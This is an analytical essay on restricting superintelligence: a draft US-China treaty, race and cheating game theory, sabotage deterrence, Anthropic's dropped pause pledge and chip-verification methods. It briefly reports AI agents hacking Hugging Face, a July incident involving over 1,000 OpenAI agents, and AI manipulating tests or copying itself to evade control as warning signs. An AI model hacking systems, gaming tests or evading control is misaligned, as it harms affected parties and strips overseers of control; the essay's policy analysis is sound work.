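The main limits are in Article IV, which prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that predate the treaty may not exceed 10^23 operations. The technical body can allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

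Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities that foreign inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory on, and the parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

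Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They include the restrictions because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in four years a permitted training run of 10^24 operations could match the capability that now takes about 8 × 10^25, well above the threshold in the Sanders bill. The draft forbids work on more efficient training, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips, and parties may not teach or publish such work. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

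Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum and lets the council order an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. The council decides by consensus, so while it has only two members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learns. In a dispute under Article XI, a country must explain itself within five days, and the council can call for sanctions or demand that the country give up hardware.

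Article XII, the most drastic, applies if sanctions and diplomacy fail. It allows a party to sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of any country that is trying to build superintelligence, including one that never signed. The other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers reject strikes against a threat that is not yet imminent. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of a country that has not joined it.

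Under Article XIII, officials test permitted models to see whether the limits need to change. Article XIV lets the council amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties, although it must invite them to a review conference every three years. Article XV sets no end date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then works towards superintelligence, it remains open to attack under Article XII. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice to withdraw.

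None of the agreement's articles specifies when the ban ends. In their overview, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, including a track record of solving alignment problems over several years and expert consensus on which methods work. In practice, the United States and China would both have to agree that the conditions were met.

Scher and colleagues concentrated their plan on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem to advance AI research substantially. They warned that once it did, governments would also have to control how people ran models, with more invasive checks. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. By the draft's own reasoning, limits on training alone would no longer be enough.

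### Three cases that test a definition

A legislator can define the banned system by its capabilities, the compute used to train it, its developer's intent or a list of precursor traits. The choice matters most for systems near the boundary. One such system might be superhuman at mathematics but poor at everything else. Another might consist of thousands of ordinary agents that together achieve what none could alone. A third might be below the threshold at release but cross it a year later, after users find better ways to prompt and train the system.

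| Basis of the ban | Mathematics system | Large team of agents | Model that improves after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Legal, because its skill is in one field | Depends on whether the team counts as one system | Legal at release, illegal later |
| Compute | Illegal if its training run was too large | Legal if the underlying model stayed under the limit | Legal unless later training exceeds a limit of its own |
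| Intent | Legal | Legal, since nobody meant to build a superintelligence | Legal for the developer, perhaps not for those who alter it |
| Precursor traits | Illegal if it greatly speeds up AI research | Illegal if the agents can hack or automate AI research | Illegal once it has a listed trait |

People fear AI's capabilities, so a capability limit gives the most sensible answer for the mathematics system. But it is hard to apply in time. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability limit and chose a compute limit only because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A test can show that a model is superintelligent only after the developer has broken the law by building it, and the test itself may be dangerous.

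A developer knows before starting whether a training run will exceed a compute limit, and inspectors can check. But the choice of limit is partly a guess. The draft treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 operations, and the Sanders bill pauses work from 10^25. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, uses 10^26, 100 times the treaty's figure, to define advanced AI, according to Congress Docket. A compute limit also applies equally to a large weather-forecasting model and a general one unless someone grants an exception.

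The team of agents is the hardest case for a compute limit, because a thousand copies of a model need no more training than one. It is also the closest to real events. The July incident involved over 1,000 OpenAI agents, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Those agents were not superintelligent even as a group. But if a law only required testing each model separately, testers would miss whatever a more capable group could do. They would need to test teams as large as those companies run.

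An intent test works in some weapons treaties, where the same chemical may be legal in a factory and illegal in a shell, but it suits superintelligence badly. Several companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, so the test would apply to them at once, but they could escape it by describing their goals differently. It also wouldn't cover superintelligence built by accident. The draft treaty's presumption avoids both problems, though only by making intent depend on the compute and research limits.

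A definition based on precursor traits best handles the cases that the other definitions miss, but it covers too much. A ban on possession also creates a problem in the third case, because someone might lawfully download an open-weight model that becomes illegal to own when a stranger discovers a new prompt. Reason notes that the bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so an owner who hadn't heard about the discovery would probably not be criminally liable, but one who had read about it and kept the file might be.

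Combining several tests looks more workable than relying on any single one. The amount of compute could determine which training runs need permission, capability tests of models and teams could determine what happens afterwards, and a regulator could keep the list of forbidden traits up to date. The draft treaty already does much of this. Its definition of superintelligence is almost unnecessary because its numerical limits and research rules would stop a developer long before anyone had to apply the definition.

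### Objections and replies

Reason complains that almost anything "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement. This is a serious fault in a law that can send people to prison, because people need to know in advance what it forbids. Supporters of a ban can answer that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a law delayed until the precise boundary was known would come too late. That is a good reason to set the limit cautiously, but it doesn't justify leaving the limit unclear, since a low compute threshold would be both cautious and clear.

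The bill might also outlaw systems that people use today. When the sponsors announced it, they said that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits listed in the bill. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would ban what frontier labs already have. This is unlikely to embarrass the sponsors, who think companies have already lost control of their models and note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to halt or delay development if it outpaced their safeguards. Still, a limit on new systems is much easier to defend than one that turns existing users into offenders. The draft treaty lets people keep running old models, and the proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap dozens of large warships, as precedent for a limit below what countries already have.

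A long ban would sacrifice more than the slowdowns Amodei proposes. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets. They would permit research on specific uses such as drug discovery, but any cures that depend on more capable general models would have to wait, perhaps for decades. They consider this worthwhile because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. Someone who put the chance at one in 10,000, or thought a few years of safety work would be enough, could reasonably reject a ban of that length. The disagreement is mostly about those estimates, and there is no agreed way to settle them.

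Another drawback of a ban is the surveillance it requires. Governments would track chips, inspect private data centres and watch where researchers work, and an authoritarian state could turn those powers on its critics. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think the present course is worse, because it might give a group of one to ten people control of the first superintelligence and, with it, unrivalled power. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. The comparison is fair for large data centres but less reassuring for researchers, whom the treaty would forbid to publish or teach certain ideas. It would fail altogether if training became so efficient that inspectors had to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves say would be morally undesirable.

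Other countries could object that the treaty makes American and Chinese dominance permanent. Those two governments would run the council, amend the text and approve each medium-sized training run anywhere. A country that refused to join would lose access to new AI chips and might face attack. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects the existing balance of power over AI, that the council can add members and that fewer vetoes allow faster decisions. They also expect the United States to give up its technological lead. These are good reasons to give the United States and China a large say, but not to deny other countries a vote on amendments that bind them.

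In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. He accepts much of the sponsors' case, including the need for an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years. The sponsors partly anticipated his objection to a unilateral ban, since the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

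## Whether rival states would keep to a limit

The most common objection to a limit on frontier AI is that a rival state would refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat. Americans usually say this about China, but the Chinese government has the same reason to worry about the United States. The objection has three premises: that racing is the rival's best choice whatever the other side does, that it would gain by cheating, and that nothing the other side offers or threatens would change its mind.

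A rival state's refusal to accept a limit is easier to deal with than cheating. A government can propose a limit that takes effect only when both states have ratified it, so it gives up little if the other refuses. The risk of refusal is a good reason not to stop alone, but it should not keep a government from proposing a joint limit.

### Two games

People who want their country to race expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, express this view as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

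| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes. Treating them as real quantities makes it possible to add something the table leaves out, which is that racing may end in disaster for the winner too. Suppose that whenever anyone races there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides, as bad as being left behind. The payoffs from racing then halve:

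| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A now does better to hold back if B does, but still does better to race if B races. Both sides prefer joint restraint, but each fears holding back alone. In a 2026 commentary for Fortune, Boris Babic and Brian Wong describe the US-China rivalry as a stag hunt.

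The two tables differ only in what governments believe about the danger. If d is the chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − d), which exceeds the 3 from joint restraint only when d is below 25%. A government that puts the risk at 10% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 50% is in an assurance game. The 25% figure depends on invented payoffs, so it matters only that a threshold exists.

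An assurance game does not guarantee restraint. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should hold back only if q is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should race however confident it is that B will hold back. Restraint also requires both governments to see the danger. If one thinks the risk is small, it will race, and the other, expecting this, will race as well.

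Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two payoffs in the first table. They cut the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With those numbers, however, a state still never does worse by racing. Racing alone has the same payoff as joint restraint, and if the other state races, racing has a higher payoff than holding back. The game becomes an assurance game only if governments believe that racing alone is worse for them than joint restraint.

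There is some evidence that beliefs are moving that way. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that American and Chinese safety frameworks have converged on the same few severe dangers. The research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column by Thorbecke in Jewish World Review. Axios reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, long a leading advocate of faster AI, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after his company's agents hacked Hugging Face. None of this shows what either government privately believes, and a government that tests for a danger may still consider it unlikely.

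The premise that the rival has already decided to race looks weaker. A state that races because it expects its rival to do so can give the rival a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study that found no good public evidence of China pursuing a race to artificial general intelligence. They added that talent still moved between countries and that many frontier models were open-weight, which would be unlikely in a real race. Chinese companies still release most of their models openly, but the rest of this evidence is more than a year old. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

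### When cheating pays

A treaty adds a possible penalty to the game. Let p be the probability that the other parties detect a violation, G the cheat's gain if they don't, and L its loss if they do. Cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL.

Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + L), so restraint holds when p is at least G/(G + L).

If a state gains 4 from cheating undetected (G) and loses 6 if caught (L), the required probability of detection is 4/10, or 40%. At 30%, the expected gain from cheating is 2.8 and the expected loss is 1.8, so a self-interested state cheats. At 50%, the gain falls to 2 and the loss rises to 3, so the state complies even though inspectors would miss half of all violations.

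A decisive advantage raises the required probability of detection. If G is 1,000 and L stays at 6, it is 99.4%, which no inspection system is likely to achieve. The other parties would need a penalty of 1,500 to bring it back to 40%. A country that already dominates its rivals could also ignore any penalty, so detection helps only if it comes early enough for the others to act. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on superintelligence than against a duty to report incidents, for example.

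The size of G depends on what the cheating government believes. A government that sees a 50% chance of losing control of its own secret project should value G at no more than half of what it would if it were sure of keeping control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead of one step would be decisive, since the winner might need a lead of many. They also note that a rival could steal the leader's model, because AI companies were generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale and only level five stops a determined, well-resourced state. These are good reasons to think G is smaller than advocates of racing suppose, but a government deciding whether to cheat may not accept them.

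A longer secret project is also more likely to be detected. If inspectors have an independent 10% chance of finding it each month, they have a 41% chance within five months and a 72% chance within a year. At G = 4 and L = 6, a state would already expect to lose slightly by cheating if the project took five months. But if recursive self-improvement cut the work to three months, the chance of detection would be only 27%, and the state would expect to gain.

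False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the benefit of being honest. If an honest country still had a 10% chance of being penalized, the detection rate needed to deter cheating in the example would rise from 40% to 46%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps strong enough to punish small violations, and that few people have proposed concrete methods of enforcement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is an exception.

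### How many racers, and what they know of each other

Countries can race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with any number of teams, n, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

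When μ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model is then solved for its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for better-informed teams. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

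| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. The winner of a crowded race is then more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions and still win. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

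These results favour an agreement made while only two countries have frontier developers, and they suggest that spreading advanced open-weight models could make a later race more dangerous. However, the percentages are not forecasts, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down and that a single winner decides the outcome.

More surprisingly, they find that public knowledge of every team's capability can increase the danger. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. At low enmity, however, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

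Under an agreement, inspectors could report whether a country was obeying a limit without revealing how good its best AI system was. The race model gives negotiators a reason to keep these two kinds of information separate. Its result seems to count against inspections, which could show each country how close the other is, but the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can use the information only to race.

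### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on threats instead of a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres. A state that broke a treaty would risk a penalty, but under MAIM it would also risk losing the project, so the threat might work even when G is enormous.

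Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model for holding rival states to a limit on AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be far less clear. A training run that might lead to dominance can look much like an ordinary one, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence assumes rivals can detect some level of progress at which stopping the project would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

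AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the most plausible route to dominance is fully autonomous AI research, which would give rivals something specific to watch for. It adds that states would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their existence, and that Russia, for instance, would not believe an American promise to use it only peacefully. This explains why states might attack, but not how they would know in time that a company had moved from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research. Amodei's account of AI already helping to build its successors suggests the change may be gradual.

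Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that sabotage would work for long. As training methods improve and companies learn to spread training across many sites, large data centres will matter less as targets. If defenders also became good at stopping spies and hackers, missile strikes would be the only means of sabotage left, and a government that misjudged what a data centre was doing could start a nuclear war. They don't reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race also increases the risk of nuclear war and sabotage might buy time for safety work.

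*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and calls MAIM "demonstrably false" because it doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium. That claim is too sweeping, because if both states expected sabotage to succeed and preferred holding back to losing a costly project, neither would gain by racing alone. But both have to expect sabotage to succeed, and a state confident in its defences would not. With a written limit, a state would at least know which activity might provoke an attack. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines such a limit with force as a last resort.

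### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China can make a deal without trusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too, as in an assurance game. That confidence can come from evidence about what the other side is doing, even if each assumes the other has bad intentions.

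Wagman would have the two governments negotiate only about catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI that copies itself and evades control or that enables a biological attack. The talks would leave aside surveillance, censorship, military use and the values AI should serve, because the governments won't agree on them. The pact would list early warning signs, including AI doing more AI research by itself, growing attempts to manipulate tests and unusual jumps in compute. If those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development work would slow or stop before anyone reached it. The pact would set no general limit on the speed of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each state is better off complying, which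 amounts to raising p and L.

Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling for technical checks that reduce the need for political trust. *If you can't trust, then verify* cites decades of nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow as evidence that enemies can make such deals. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes monitoring compute much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium.

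Wagman's own precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In an earlier commentary for Fortune (2026), Wagman credits it with changing behaviour on a large scale, without decades of treaty ratification, by combining shared standards, expert reviews and real consequences. The comparison is useful for banks and smaller countries, which suffer if foreign banks avoid them. It is less convincing for the United States and China, which are members and too important to the world economy for others to isolate easily. G is also much smaller for money laundering, because no country expects to dominate the world through it.

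Agreeing on the warning signs may be harder still. Anthropic tried something similar with its own models, setting capability levels that would trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that some models clearly approached a level but that staff could not tell whether the models had passed it. The models passed most of the quick tests for biological risks, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Two rival governments would have the same difficulty and much more reason to interpret an unclear result in their own favour. Wagman's pact would need a rule for unclear results, such as slowing down until further tests rule the danger out.

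### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's policy also shows how competition weakens a developer's promise to pause alone. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

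Besides competition, Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause included unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet without government help. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old promise already had an exception, in a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. They worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

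In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic makes some promises conditional on what competitors do. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. The July 2026 version keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

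This is how a player in an assurance game would behave, but the promises may rarely apply. Anthropic seldom has a long lead, and it cannot reliably check the safeguards of every competitor, especially those in China. It later delayed pretraining in November without a matching promise from its rivals, which is more encouraging. A company can evidently delay briefly despite competitive pressure, but the episode does not show that one would stop for a year. States may find stopping even harder, because nobody can impose a common rule on rival great powers as a government can on competing companies.

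### Spending a lead or widening it

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. The dispute is over whether the United States should use some of its lead over China to proceed more cautiously now or widen that lead first.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that they mainly needed to avoid squandering their advantage. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools for making them were the most important factor the United States could control to keep China from catching up. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports the case for keeping a lead, since a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more precautions. But in the model the leader always turns a longer lead into safety, while a real government might use it to build more capable systems sooner.

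The opposing argument is that the lead may never be more useful than it is now. If AI becomes dangerous within a year or two, a state that saves its lead for later may wait too long to use it. Trying to widen the lead can also convince the other side that it is in a race. According to Thorbecke's column, the challenge is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is not a pretext for holding China back, and chip controls make that harder.

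A slowdown might also shrink the US lead less than expected. *America First*, a blog post from 2026, suggests that if trailing developers depend heavily on American advances, a coordinated slowdown by US companies would slow them too. The post describes this as speculation. Even if the effect is real, Chinese developers have their own researchers and chips, so they would probably narrow the gap during a long delay.

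IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States maintain its AI lead while using its dialogue with China to prepare guidelines and verification measures. This is a reasonable way to keep options open, but it postpones deciding when to slow down. A government that says it will use its lead to slow down later should state in advance how large a lead is enough, because otherwise it can always find a reason to wait. How it widens the lead also matters, since chip controls can do so by slowing China, whereas faster American training also brings dangerous capabilities closer.

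## Checking compliance with a limit on AI development

A treaty deters cheating only if inspectors, whoever employs them, have a good enough chance of detecting it. To enforce a limit on training, they need to know where the advanced chips are, what they are running and what the resulting model can do. This requires both a full list of data centres and close monitoring of the listed sites, because a forbidden training run could take place at a listed site or somewhere else.

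Most proposals begin with chips because few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy code and data. Yonadav Shavit set out the basic scheme in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Developers would keep enough information for inspectors to confirm how they had trained the model, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. Researchers have since added much detail and found several weaknesses.

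A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, if each chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H100. Such a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% utilisation, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days.

### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. A registry could record every chip at the factory and track it through packaging to a declared data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at a handful of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten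 expect this to remain feasible for some years, but they assess only technical feasibility. Because China claims Taiwan as its territory, negotiators might find it harder to agree on who should inspect TSMC than on what to count.

A registry shows where a chip was installed, but the chip may have moved since. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. Location checks could expose some of this smuggling. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, and a disconnected chip sends no reply, so inspectors would have to follow up on chips that stopped responding.

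Chips that companies already own are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the stock to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of many of the remaining chips could be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could carry out more than 30 runs of 10^26 operations at once.

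Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the smallest size the program can reliably detect, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

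Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW, but the smallest of these are hard to identify by power use because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much.

The 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 29 MW, well within the range that satellites can detect. A violator willing to take longer could instead use 10,000 chips for 290 days, which would keep the site near the limit of detection. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although one with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal.

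If the registry recorded every new chip, inspectors would have to search thoroughly only once, for the chips that existed when the treaty began. Their number would shrink as old chips failed, but better training methods would make each remaining chip more useful.

### What the chips are running

Switching off a declared data centre is the surest way to stop it from breaking a limit. Inspectors can confirm that the power is off and leave tamper-proof cameras behind. But most proposals allow some work to continue, such as serving existing models to customers, and the chips used for this can also train new models.

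*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any of these could eventually verify compliance alone, but they recommend using several because each has different weaknesses.

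Several of the technical methods depend on re-running part of the declared work. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on computers they trust, and check that they arrive at the next snapshot. If a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 20, inspectors who re-run ten intervals have an 18% chance of picking at least one false one, and those who re-run 100 have an 88% chance. For a run of 10^26 operations, re-running 100 intervals would take 10^25 operations, or 2,900 chips for 100 days, so inspectors would need a substantial data centre of their own.

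Re-running declared work can confirm that it took place, but the same chips may also have done something else. Inspectors therefore have to estimate how much computing the site could have done, for example from its power use, and compare that with the declared total. A 5% error in the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips would be equivalent to 5,000 chips, enough for a run of 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The problems that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved include estimating expected power use more accurately and detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

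Network traffic is another source of evidence, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. Inspectors would still have to determine from the record whether the activity was allowed, and the method would not help them find undeclared clusters.

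#### Keeping secrets while proving compliance

Developers have good reason to keep inspectors away from their models and code, which a rival could steal and use. Governments have even stronger reasons where the same chips do military or intelligence work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that the parties build and guard together, and where neither can see the other's data. A check would go roughly like this:

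1. Equipment at the developer's site produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it.
2. The developer later sends the data, encrypted, to the shared data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment, so the developer cannot substitute an innocent version.
4. The computers run the other side's tests, which also stay secret.
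5. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the commitments, but the chips are hard to trust. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not rule out a hidden function in an American design, nor could the United States rule one out in a Chinese design. Devices outside the chip can be simpler, and the parties could make them together in older factories and inspect them more thoroughly.

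A technically sound device is of little use if one government suspects the other of tampering with it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, therefore discusses how to develop verification tools that both countries can trust.

#### What people can report

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them soonest. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knew about a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project known to 100 people would have a 63% chance of being exposed, while one known to ten would have about a 10% chance. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will probably become less reliable.

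These methods matter most for limits on research, because many experiments need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, including whistleblowing, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher, who led the work on the 15-article draft treaty, warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Search warrants also depend on courts and police that the other country has no particular reason to trust.

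### Why compute thresholds lose force

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many tests into a single capability scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After two years at that rate, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 2.8 × 10^24, a 36th as much. A developer would need about 800 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000.

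The table applies the same calculation to limits in existing laws and proposals:

| Training operations | Where the figure appears | Chips needed for 100 days now | Chips needed for the same capability in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 290 | 8 |
| 10^25 | Pause in the Sanders-Casar bill | 2,900 | 80 |
| 10^26 | Safety duties in California and New York law | 29,000 | 800 |
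| 10^27 | Bans proposed separately by Miotti and Aguirre | 290,000 | 8,000 |

After about seven months at the sixfold rate, the run in the example would fall below 10,000 chips, roughly the size that satellites can reliably find. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assumed, this would take about a year.

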